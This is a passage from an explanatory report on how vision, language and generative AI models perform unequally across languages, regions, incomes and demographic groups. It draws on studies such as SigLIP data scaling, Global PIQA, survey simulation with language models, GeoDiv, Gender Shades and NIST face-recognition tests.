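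The team trained SigLIP models of three sizes on each collection. Every model processed 100 billion pairs, so those trained on the smallest collection processed each picture 100 times. Models of the same size therefore used the same amount of computing, and only the variety of pictures differed. These are the results for the largest model.

| Test (accuracy, %) | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
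|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| Matching COCO pictures to English captions | 51.4 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| Naming objects in Dollar Street | 50.0 | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| Naming objects in GeoDE | 94.0 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Naming landmarks | 51.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Guessing the country of a Dollar Street picture | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 |
| Matching pictures to Telugu captions | 3.6 | 26.9 | 34.7 |

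Wang and colleagues found that increasing the dataset from 10 billion to 100 billion training examples made almost no difference on ImageNet or COCO. Performance did not change significantly across the tests they call Western-centric, but it improved significantly across their tests of cultural diversity.

Most of that cultural gain came from recognising where a picture was taken, and getting better at this did not reliably help a model recognise objects such as stoves and toothbrushes. The middle-sized model's accuracy at guessing the country rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, but its accuracy at naming the objects in the same collection fell slightly, from 51.9% to 51.0%.

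Telugu best supports the argument for scale. About 0.036% of the web pages in the data are in Telugu, which would be roughly 360,000 pages in a billion and 36 million in 100 billion. The model trained on the smallest collection could hardly use Telugu at all. But even 100 billion pages were too few for Maori, which accounts for 0.001% of the data. The largest model matched fewer than 1% of pictures to their Maori captions.

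### The income gap stayed near 30 points

Wang and colleagues write that the larger dataset reduces disparity, which their figures support for GeoDE but barely for Dollar Street. The table gives the gap in points between the best-served and worst-served groups (income groups in Dollar Street, regions in GeoDE).

| Test and model size | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, small | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
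| Dollar Street, medium | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Dollar Street, large | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| GeoDE, small | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| GeoDE, medium | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| GeoDE, large | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

When the training data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion examples, the average accuracy gap on Dollar Street fell from 30.9 to 30.5 points. For the large model, the gap narrowed mostly because accuracy in the richest homes fell from 66.9% to 66.1%. Accuracy in the poorest homes rose only from 33.9% to 34.1%.

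The average regional gap on GeoDE fell from 4.2 points to 3.3, but accuracy was already above 88% in every region. The large model's error rate on images from Africa was about 1.7 times its rate on images from Europe, whether it was trained on the smallest collection or the largest.

Larger models did not close the income gap either. With 100 billion pictures, moving from the small model to the large one raised accuracy by 2.1 points in the poorest homes and 5.1 points in the richest. The Dollar Street results in *STAMP* fit this pattern.

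Some of the 30-point gap may remain no matter how much data a model is trained on, because the test used the same imperfect matches between Dollar Street's topics and ImageNet's classes that inflated the gap in Gaviria Rojas and colleagues' results.

Extra data also did not reduce one measure of gender bias. When the researchers gave each model random ImageNet pictures, it matched them more closely with the word "male" than with "female" about 85% of the time, whatever the size of the dataset. Links between gender and occupations such as "secretary" and "manager" did not weaken either. More data of the same kind gives a model more examples of the same associations.

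### Changing the mix instead of the amount

A language that makes up 0.04% of a dataset will still make up 0.04% of a randomly sampled dataset ten times the size. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of changing the shares. They took seven languages that together made up 0.8% of the data, including Telugu, Maori, Swahili and Hindi, and repeated their examples until each language made up 1%.

For the middle-sized model, average accuracy at matching pictures and captions in those languages changed as follows.

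| Dataset | Original mix (%) | Rebalanced mix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion pairs | 22.9 | 28.0 |
| 100 billion pairs | 25.0 | 29.9 |

Rebalancing the smaller dataset helped the less common languages more than collecting ten times as much data. In the dataset of 100 billion image-text pairs, rebalancing raised accuracy at finding the Swahili caption for a picture from 20.5% to 34.2%. It lowered scores by about 0.3 points both on ImageNet and in the more common languages.

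Rebalancing the training data by language did not improve recognition of household objects. Accuracy on Dollar Street stayed at about 51%, and accuracy on African pictures in GeoDE fell by about a point. Repeating Swahili captions trains a model more on Swahili but adds no new pictures of kitchens in Swahili-speaking homes.

The researchers also compared three ways of choosing 5 billion pairs, again using the middle-sized model. The first took English pairs at random, the second kept English pairs with high CLIP scores, and the third used a filter that the team had trained on multilingual data to detect whether a caption fits its picture.

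| Selection (accuracy, %) | ImageNet | Landmarks | Dollar Street objects | Dollar Street country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random English pairs | 75.7 | 55.8 | 50.6 | 27.5 |
| CLIP filter | 76.1 | 53.6 | 48.6 | 17.2 |
| Multilingual filter | 73.6 | 29.8 | 52.9 | 12.2 |

Both filters removed much of the information about places. The CLIP filter also lowered accuracy on household objects, but the multilingual filter raised it. A filter can therefore make a model much worse at recognising landmarks and countries without making it worse at recognising household objects.

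### Training on captions from the whole web

Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, reported a more encouraging result for scale. They trained CLIP models from scratch on captions in more than 300 languages, without translating them or scoring them with an older model. They first compiled lists of words and article titles from Wikipedia and WordNet for each language, then looked for these entries in captions. To stop common things from crowding out rare ones, they sampled the matches for each entry with probability

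chance of selection = min(1, t / n)

Here n is the number of captions that match the entry, and t is a threshold. If t is 20,000 and an entry has 2 million matches, each matching caption has a 1% chance of being selected through that entry, while the method keeps every caption that matches a rare entry. Each language has its own threshold, because one suited to English would let common entries dominate a language with fewer captions.

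Earlier multilingual models had usually done worse in English than English-only ones. Chuang and colleagues saw the same loss with a model as large as OpenAI's biggest CLIP. In the next larger model, adding non-English captions raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 81.3%. They also lengthened training in proportion to the added data, so the new image-caption pairs did not replace English ones.

This fits the likely reason Nguyen and colleagues got the opposite result on ImageNet from Pouget and colleagues. Foreign pictures seem to do harm only when they take training time or capacity away from English ones, so a developer with a large enough budget may not have to choose between the two.

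There is less evidence about gaps. The main multilingual results are averages, such as 50.2% on *Babel-ImageNet* (2023), which translates ImageNet's class names into many languages. A high score there means that a model can match images to those names in more languages, but the benchmark doesn't compare accuracy on images from rich and poor homes.

A larger model can be worse for some languages. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) compares the parts of a street scene that a model picks out for prompts in English and in other languages. With the smaller model, the overlap with English was 0.114 higher for well-resourced languages than for three low-resource ones. With the larger model, that gap grew to 0.143, as the overlap fell for Basque and Luxembourgish and rose for Arabic and Chinese. The study covers only two models and one kind of scene, so it is weak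 evidence of a general trend.

### Misleading clues in 194 models

Models also fail when they rely on a clue that is usually but not always right. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested this on 194 public vision-language models with 63 million to 3.6 billion weights.

In one of their tests, CelebA, a model has to tell whether a celebrity has blonde hair. Gender is the misleading clue, because few of the blonde people are men. In the other, UrbanCars, a model has to tell city cars, such as saloons, from country cars, such as pickups, in artificial pictures. The two misleading clues are the background, which is either city or country, and an object beside the car, such as a traffic light or a cow. The type of car, the background and the object combine into eight groups, and the researchers recorded accuracy on the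 group where the model did worst.

They then calculated rank correlations, which measure how closely two orderings agree, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation.

| Correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Dataset size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better on ImageNet but no better at resisting two misleading clues at once. Model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 when both clues were right, but at only 0.16 when both were wrong. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of context, which helps only when the context fits.

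They also compared 26 pairs of models that differed only in size. The larger model scored higher 25 times on ImageNet. On UrbanCars it scored higher 12 times and lower 13 times, with an average loss of 4.2 points. Individual results varied so much that this average is poor evidence that size does harm. One SigLIP 2 design scored 82.4% at its smallest size, 34.4% at the next and 50.4% at its largest. The largest Meta CLIP 2 model in the comparison scored 83.0% on ImageNet but 31.2% on UrbanCars, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Results also depended on how the prompts were worded, and with another set the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

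Dataset size was a better predictor, though much of its effect may come from very small datasets. In one family of unfiltered collections, average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 21.2% with 13 million pairs to 62.0% with a billion, then fell slightly to 60.8% with 12.8 billion.

Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful data selection. Models trained on one curated set of 2 billion pairs averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for a set of 2.5 billion that they describe as unfiltered. They attribute the whole difference to curation, but the models also had different designs. The second set may also have been filtered, since Chuang and colleagues describe an earlier collection of 2.5 billion pairs that its makers selected from the same web archive. In a closer comparison, models trained on filtered and unfiltered sets of about a billion pairs both averaged 62.0%. Some kinds of curation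 may help a great deal, but filtering does not guarantee an improvement.

None of these pictures tests how models perform across regions or incomes. A model that relied on tiled walls to recognise a stove would fail in a home without them, much as a model that relied on surroundings to recognise vehicles would fail on a pickup beside a traffic light. However, Gustafson and colleagues found that unusual backgrounds were not the main cause of errors in poor homes, where the objects themselves often looked different. A model that was unaffected by the misleading clues in UrbanCars could therefore still fail to recognise a charcoal stove.

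## Whose languages, views and surroundings generative models reproduce

Mistakes are harder to count when a model writes answers or draws pictures than when it labels photographs. The label "bucket" on a charcoal stove is clearly wrong, but a single prompt can have many acceptable answers or pictures. A generative model may process some people's language poorly. It may also misrepresent their views, for example by generating an answer for a health ministry that says older people distrust a vaccine most of them accept. Or it may draw every house in their country as the same crumbling house, even though no single picture is wrong.

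### Languages with little text

Language models learn by predicting the next word in huge collections of text, mostly from the web, where the mix of languages is very different from the mix people speak. Telugu, for instance, is the first language of about 1% of the world's people but made up less than 0.04% of the web pages in Wang and colleagues' collection.

Developers then filter the text, which can make the imbalance worse. Software usually identifies each page's language first, but it does this poorly for languages that were rare in its training data, so it may discard a page or label it as a related language. Lists of banned words, meant to remove pornography and abuse, can also remove health advice or discussions of gay life. Some quality filters favour text that resembles an encyclopedia, so they are more likely to exclude dialects and casual conversation.

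Filtering a dataset cannot add knowledge that nobody wrote down. For example, most people in a community may know how to prepare a local dish that no web page explains in their language.

### Global PIQA

*Global PIQA* (2025) tests this kind of everyday knowledge in 141 languages and dialects. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote the questions, mostly in languages they speak themselves. Each question gives a situation and two possible answers, and an average native speaker should know which is right. One team spent a month adapting sentences they heard from family and friends. Another read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents to check that the wording sounded natural.

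Of the 146 teams, 128 drafted their questions entirely by hand. Sixteen had a language model write first drafts, and only two of these reported what share they kept, 14.6% and 22.0%. A team working in Tamil, which has tens of millions of speakers, gave up on machine-written drafts because they were "consistently inadequate". The organisers selected 100 questions for each of 136 languages and dialects, and about 60% of these concern local foods, customs or other matters specific to a culture.

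A model could score lower on these questions in one language because it is worse at that language or because the questions in that language are harder. The organisers therefore wrote a second set of 103 questions in English, about such things as the properties of objects and the order of events. They avoided local customs as far as possible and had the questions translated into 131 languages and dialects.

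On this second set, the strongest model tested answered 100% of the questions correctly in English and 32% in Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. With only 103 questions, the Ekpeye score has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the model may have done no better than guessing.

Ekpeye is the extreme case. Scores in many widely spoken languages were close to those in English, and some models averaged over 90% across all the languages. The best downloadable model did worse, averaging more than 25% lower on sub-Saharan African languages than on European and East Asian ones. Because the second set avoids local customs, these gaps mostly reflect how well the models understand the languages, though poor translations could explain some of the difference.

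### English is not always the best language

The amount of text in a language does not fully determine how well a model understands it. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on short scenarios in 12 languages. In one scenario, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Forty native speakers of each language took the same test. The table shows estimated accuracy for seven of the languages.

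| Language | People (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Grok-3 (%) | DeepSeek-V3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Turkish | 96 | 78 | 85 | 88 |
| Arabic | 95 | 77 | 79 | 74 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

None of the three models did best in English. They did better in languages whose vocabulary is closer to Spanish, which may be why GPT-4o scored ten points higher in Catalan than in English. A small language may benefit from what a model has learned from larger related languages, but Ekpeye's closest relatives also have little text on the web.

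The low Japanese scores are harder to explain, because there is plenty of Japanese text and the Japanese speakers found the questions easy. The number of speakers mattered more for languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, but that cannot explain the Japanese scores. The models are now old, so the ranking of languages may have changed, and the test covers only one narrow skill.

How researchers translate a test also affects the gaps they find. An instruction to list things beginning with the letter A makes no sense in a language without that letter. For *The GaoYao Benchmark*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 20 professional linguists adapt two English tests of writing and conversation to 19 languages, replacing such questions where necessary. On older multilingual tests, the small model Qwen3-14B had scored close to one many times its size, but the adapted tests separated strong models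 from weak ones more clearly. Liu and colleagues report a severe "digital divide" between regions. However, another language model scored the answers to the open-ended questions, and its scores may be least reliable in the languages it handles least well.

### Comparing a model with a survey

Researchers find out whose opinions a model reproduces by giving it survey questions and comparing its answers with people's. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) established the method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, using multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they could treat the probabilities of the answer options like the percentages in a poll.

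The comparison needs a measure of how far apart two sets of percentages are. For options that have an order, such as "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", a common choice is the Wasserstein distance:

distance = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|

Here F(k) is the share of people who chose one of the first k options, and G(k) is the same share for the model's answers. Suppose 30% of people disagree, 40% are neutral and 30% agree, while the model always answers "neutral". The average answer is the same, but the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 because the model never gives the answers of the 60% who agree or disagree.

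Santurkar and colleagues found that the models of the time reflected some groups' opinions much better than others'. The opinions of people aged 65 and over were among the worst reflected. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group reduced the mismatch but did not eliminate it.

Part of this result may come from the form of the questions. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* tested 43 models on questions from the US Census Bureau and found that they favoured certain positions and labels, such as whichever option was labelled "A". When the researchers shuffled the options to cancel this out, the answers spread almost evenly across them. A model that picks at random will seem to represent any group whose answers are evenly spread.

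Researchers can also prompt a model to write out the percentage of people who would choose each answer. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares this method with reading the probabilities the model assigns to the answers, and reports that the two can disagree even about which answer is the most popular. Whether a model appears to hold a group's views therefore depends on the method researchers use.

Many recent studies instead simulate individuals, giving the model a description of a person and asking it to answer as that person would. Researchers can score such a simulation by how many individuals it gets right or by how closely its totals match the group's, and the two scores can conflict. If 60% of a group support a policy, a model that answers "support" for everyone will be right about 60% of the individuals, but its total will show unanimous support. A model that answers "support" for a random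 60% of them will be right about only 52% of individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but its total will be correct. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found this kind of conflict in practice. In one of its surveys, the models also avoided the neutral option, which people often choose because they have no opinion.

### When the survey average beats the model

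Companies now sell simulated surveys as a cheap substitute for polling. In September 2026, Pew published its test of "digital twins", models told to answer as particular people. Smith and colleagues, in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), concluded that the simulations estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), a chapter of the same report, reports that the simulations tended to exaggerate differences between groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

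In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) asked three leading models to answer survey questions as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment, and compared their answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. They were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

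Doing worse than the survey average is a more serious failure than it may sound. Suppose a group's true answer differs from the average by d, and the model has the average exactly right but estimates the difference as k × d. The model's error is then |k − 1| × |d|, while the average's error is |d|. The model's error is smaller whenever k is between 0 and 2, even if the model shrinks a real difference almost to nothing or nearly doubles it. To do worse than the average, the model must get the direction of the difference wrong, more than double the difference, or be wrong about the population as a whole.

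*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared models' predictions with people's answers to new survey questions. The researchers recorded the predictions before they saw the answers, so the models could not have memorised them. The models predicted the right direction but underestimated the difference between city and county residents in how long they keep their windows open (0.07 on the study's scale, when the actual difference was 0.41). They also predicted that Black residents would keep windows open for much less time than white residents (−0.41), but the actual difference was small and in the other direction (0.11). The researchers suggest that access to air conditioning, a detail a model could easily miss, may explain this. Overall, the models correctly predicted the direction of group differences for three of the four ways of dividing people that the study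 tested.

Studies disagree about whether models usually exaggerate group differences or shrink them. Pew found exaggeration. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* found that a simulation called THESEUS made every group look more evenly split than it was. Its error was 13.8 percentage points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, compared with 6.6 for the public as a whole. Ratto found both patterns, depending on the topic. Ratto also found that different models could distort the same group's answer to the same question in different ways, which means no single correction would work for all models.

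Studies also disagree about which groups are hardest to simulate. *Prompt changes* cites work that found the worst results for people over 65 and other work that found models often misportrayed Generation Z. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested 18 models in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* and found them weaker on less common combinations, such as Black Republicans. A model that accurately predicts how most Black voters and most Republicans answer may still predict poorly for someone who is both.

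### Showing the model the overall result

The poor results for groups depend partly on what information the model receives. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures a simulation by how many real members of a group a pollster would have to interview to get an equally accurate estimate. For a question on which a group divides evenly, the typical error E from interviewing n people is

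E = √(0.25 / n)

In new polls broken down by political party, using the overall result as the estimate for each party was as accurate as surveying 11 respondents, an error of about 15 points. The best current models beat this baseline without being given the overall result, and all eleven GPT and Claude models beat it when given the result. The three smallest open models did not beat it even with the result, and their estimates were only as accurate as surveying 3 to 9 respondents.

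The overall result helps because it corrects the model's error about the population. A pollster can ask the model for both the group's answer and everyone's answer, and add the difference between them to the real overall result. If the model's two errors are both of typical size σ and have a correlation of ρ, the error in the difference is

σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

If the errors in the two answers have a correlation of 0.9, most of the error cancels in the subtraction, and less than half of σ remains. If the correlation is below 0.5, the remaining error is larger than σ, so subtracting makes the estimate worse. This probably explains why the benefit for GPT and Claude models dropped sharply, to between 14 and 65 respondents, when the researchers requested the two answers separately.

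These results do not necessarily contradict Ratto's. Political parties disagree sharply, so the overall result is a poor estimate of either party's views and easy to improve on. On an older American survey with 20 mostly demographic groups, the overall result was already as accurate as surveying 36 members of a group, with an error of about 8 points. Ratto's groups were of that kind, and his models did not have the overall result.

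More information about individuals also helps. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review, describes a study in which models predicted 60.4% of people's answers correctly, and 72.8% after receiving survey and interview material about them. When the same people took the survey again, they repeated 79.5% of their answers. Age, race and income only weakly predict what someone thinks, so a model that relies on them has to fill in the rest from generalisations about the group.

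### Should a model mirror the public?

All these tests count a close match with the public as success. That standard suits a model standing in for survey respondents better than one that answers people's questions. If 30% of a country believes a false claim about vaccines, a model that matched the public exactly would repeat the claim to 30% of its users. On a question of values, a model that always gave the majority view would never express a minority's, and one that chose views in proportion to their popularity would give each user an answer that depended on chance.

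A model can describe how opinion is divided without adopting any of the opinions. The errors that Ratto and Pew found would still matter, because the description has to be accurate about what different groups think. Surveys cannot settle whether a model should also express views of its own, or whose views those should be. Even a developer who wanted a model to reproduce public opinion exactly would have to choose which population to match, and a model that matched Americans would misrepresent most of the people who use it.

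The case for replacing polls with simulations is even weaker. In *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026), Ben Recht, whose team rebuilt ImageNet's test set, asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. He accepts that a forecaster can predict an election without talking to anyone, since the vote count will show who was right. A measurement of what people think today has no such check, and a simulation adds no new evidence about them. In Verasight's test, THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, a question pollsters ask constantly, but was off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less familiar questions. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because they all shared the same model's mistakes.

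Pew has ruled out simulated opinion in its own surveys, as Deane explains in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (2026). Verasight sells surveys of real people and Pew's reputation depends on them, so both have a stake in the question, but the studies by university researchers also found large errors for some groups.

### Sixteen countries in generated pictures

When someone asks an image generator for "a photo of a house in Nigeria", the generator has to fill in details the request leaves out, such as the walls, the road and the family's wealth. *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied what generators add, using FLUX.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion, all of which anyone can download. Each generator made 250 pictures of each of ten common things, including houses, cars and stoves, for each of 16 countries, for a total of 160,000 pictures.

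A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answered questions about every picture, such as what kind of road it showed. It also rated the wealth on display and the condition of the object from 1 to 5. To measure variety, the researchers took the share p of pictures with each answer and calculated

H = −Σ p log p

diversity = (eᴴ − 1) / (K − 1)

where K is the number of possible answers. The quantity eᴴ is the effective number of different answers, much like the Vendi score described earlier. The diversity score is 0 if all the pictures get the same answer and 1 if every answer is equally common. Stable Diffusion 3.5 gave 99% of Egyptian houses stone walls and 88% of British houses brick ones. If all the other houses in each country shared one other material, the effective number of materials would be 1.06 for Egypt and 1.44 for Britain.

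The generators made India, Nigeria and Colombia look poor and worn by default, while the United States, Britain and Japan received the highest ratings. Across the four generators, 77% of cars pictured in Nigeria were on dirt or gravel roads, while 85% of those pictured in the United States were on paved ones. The newer generators produced less varied pictures. FLUX.1's pictures scored high for wealth and upkeep but low for visual variety, which suggests that their polish came with some loss of diversity.

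A low diversity score is not always a fault, because the score measures how fully the pictures cover the possible answers, not how well they match a country's actual houses. Most British houses are brick, so an accurate set of pictures would score lower on building material. An accurate set would also show some difference in wealth between Nigeria and Japan, since Nigeria is poorer. The stronger evidence of stereotyping is that none of the generators showed a wide range of wealth within any country, although Nigeria has mansions and Japan has run-down flats.

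The wealth ratings also depend on Gemini, which may itself reproduce stereotypes. Basu, Singh and colleagues compared its ratings with those of people from the countries shown and found correlations of 0.76 for wealth and 0.69 for condition. But they could not find enough participants in Nigeria or Turkey, so no Nigerians checked the ratings behind one of the main findings. The figures for roads are more reliable, since a dirt road is easier to identify than poverty.

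Another study from 2026 found that video generators perform fairly evenly across regions. Both findings can be true, because a generator can draw every region equally convincingly and still show some only as poor. The kind of subject may also matter, since people photograph famous monuments far more often than ordinary stoves.

### Pre-training or later training

A generative model's faults may come from its pre-training data or from what its developers did afterwards. Developers of most chat models have raters compare possible answers, then train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. The preferences of a few thousand raters can therefore change how a model answers everyone.

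Language gaps probably come mainly from pre-training. A model trained on almost no Ekpeye text cannot learn the language from people's preferences between English answers. Wang and colleagues raised accuracy in rare languages by rebalancing the languages in image-text data, which supports this explanation.

Later training affects the opinions that models express. Santurkar and colleagues compared models before and after training on human feedback, and found that the feedback-trained models gave answers closer to the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. The finding about answer order weakens this evidence, particularly for the models without feedback training, whose answers may have been close to random.

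A model may also have learned more about a group than its answers show. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang estimated the opinions of 22 demographic groups from models' internal numbers instead of their words. These estimates matched people's answers 52–66% better than the models' output did. Some misreporting must therefore arise between what a model has learned and what it outputs, and collecting more text from the group would not necessarily correct it. But the result does not show that preference training causes the difference.

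To separate the two causes, researchers need to compare the same model before and after its later training. Companies rarely release the earlier version of their best models, so outsiders cannot make this comparison for the systems that concerned Pew and Ratto.

The evidence on pictures is weaker. The audit of captions found that few web captions mention African countries. Many of the English ones that do may come from news reports and charity appeals, which would favour pictures of poverty, but this explanation is plausible rather than tested. The four generators in *GeoDiv* differ in their designs, training data and later tuning, so nobody can tell from their pictures which of these differences made the newer generators' output less varied. An experiment like Pouget and colleagues' could train otherwise identical image generators on different captions to show how much of the poverty in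 generated pictures of Nigeria comes from the data.

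## Consequences in face recognition and medicine

When a face-recognition system or diagnostic model makes a mistake, the harm depends on the kind of mistake. A model can be equally accurate overall for two groups and still make the more harmful kind of mistake mostly in one of them.

### Two kinds of error

A face-recognition system turns each photograph of a face into a list of numbers, then scores how similar two lists are. If the score is above a threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. A false match pairs photographs of two different people, and a missed match fails to pair two photographs of the same person. A diagnostic model also has a threshold, and it can raise a false alarm about a healthy patient or miss a disease.

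| Error | Who bears most of the harm |
|---|---|
| False match when unlocking a phone | The phone's owner, because a stranger gets in |
| False match in a police search | An innocent person, who becomes a suspect |
| Missed match at a border gate | The traveller, who has to queue for an officer |
| Missed match in a police search | The victims, because the offender stays unidentified |
| Missed disease | The patient, who gets treatment late or not at all |
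| False alarm about a disease | The patient, who has needless tests, and others waiting for the same tests |

In 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body that tests face-recognition programs, distinguished between the effects of missed and false matches. A missed match "might be merely an inconvenience" for someone unlocking a phone, NIST said in a comment quoted by MeriTalk. It said a false match in a database search is more serious because it adds the wrong person to a list of candidates for further scrutiny.

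Raising the threshold for a match prevents some false matches but causes more missed ones. A single threshold can also produce different error rates in two groups, even if the model separates sick from healthy people equally well in both. Suppose a diagnostic model's scores for sick and healthy patients follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, sick patients average 2 and healthy ones 0. In group B, every score is half a point lower, so the averages are 1.5 and −0.5. With the threshold at 1, the model misses about 16% of sick patients in group A and 31% in group B, and it wrongly flags about 16% of healthy patients in group A and 7% in group B.

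| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients the model catches | 84% | 69% |
| Healthy patients it flags by mistake | 16% | 7% |
| AUC | 92% | 92% |

The model misses almost twice as much disease in group B, but lowering that group's threshold to 0.5 would remove the difference without new training data. A gap in one kind of error therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned less about a group.

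### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known test of face software by skin tone. It covered programs sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female, not programs that match faces.

The 2018 paper "Gender Shades" first examined two existing test sets of face photos. In IJB-A, which the US government had designed to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin. In Adience, 86.2% did. Women with darker skin made up only 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience, so a program could do badly on them and still score well overall.

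Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own dataset from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker. These were the error rates in spring 2017.

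| Program | Darker women (%) | Darker men (%) | Lighter women (%) | Lighter men (%) | Everyone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Neither skin tone nor sex alone accounts for this pattern. Face++ was slightly more accurate on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, but it misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women.

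The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the range of skin tones was widest. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker women there and nobody else. The South African set included only about 27 lighter women, but if the program had misclassified them at the same rate, the chance of its getting them all right would have been less than one in a thousand.

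The companies did not disclose their training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could not trace the errors to it. They suggest that skin colour may not be the whole cause, since darker skin may go along with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training pictures.

All three companies' programs had improved by August 2018, when Raji and Buolamwini retested them for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker women. This contrast suggests that publicity from the first audit prompted the improvements. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data, but it had also improved the classifier, so the new data may not explain all of its gains.

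### False matches by country, sex and age

Face matching is also less accurate for some groups than for others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* measures false matches by comparing good frontal portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets a single threshold for each algorithm so that about one comparison in 33,000 overall gives a false match.

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by a NIST researcher, shows how much the rate can vary around that figure. These results are for a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics, on pairs of men aged 20 to 35 who were born in the same country.

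| Country of birth | False matches |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

The rates were much higher for some groups of women. The algorithm falsely matched about one pair in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. These figures are for a single algorithm, and others differ substantially. But NIST had already found in 2019 that false matches were more common among women, East Asians, Africans, the old and the very young. In its continuing tests, the rate depends on demographic group for most algorithms.

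In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the Security Industry Association objects that such ratios make small numbers sound alarming. In one of NIST's examples from 2019, the false-match rate was ten times as high for Black women as for white men, but it was still only 0.1%. The objection is reasonable for unlocking a phone, which involves one comparison. It is much weaker for a search, which compares a face with everyone in a database. If the database has N people and each comparison has a false-match rate of FMR, the chance of at least one false match is

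1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

which is close to N × FMR when that product is small. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against 500 known cheats. With a false-match rate of one in a million, it would wrongly flag about five visitors a day. At 0.1%, it would flag nearly 4,000.

The number of false matches also depends on who is in the database. In another of Grother's examples, a database contains 20,000 people from one group, with a false-match rate of one in 100,000, and 80,000 from a second group, with a rate of one in 10 million. Nobody falsely matches anyone from the other group. A thousand searches for people from each group, none of whom is in the database, would produce about 200 false matches for the first group and 8 for the second. If the police photographed twice as many people from the first group, its false matches would double to about 400 with the same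 algorithm. With some search algorithms, though, the false-match rate stays roughly constant as the database grows.

### Training data or bad photographs?

False matches and missed matches tend to have different causes. NIST attributes false matches mainly to faces that are physically alike, and finds them even in excellent photographs. Similarity scores can also be higher overall for one group, like the shifted scores in the diagnostic example. NIST says this can happen when the training data contain too few people from that group.

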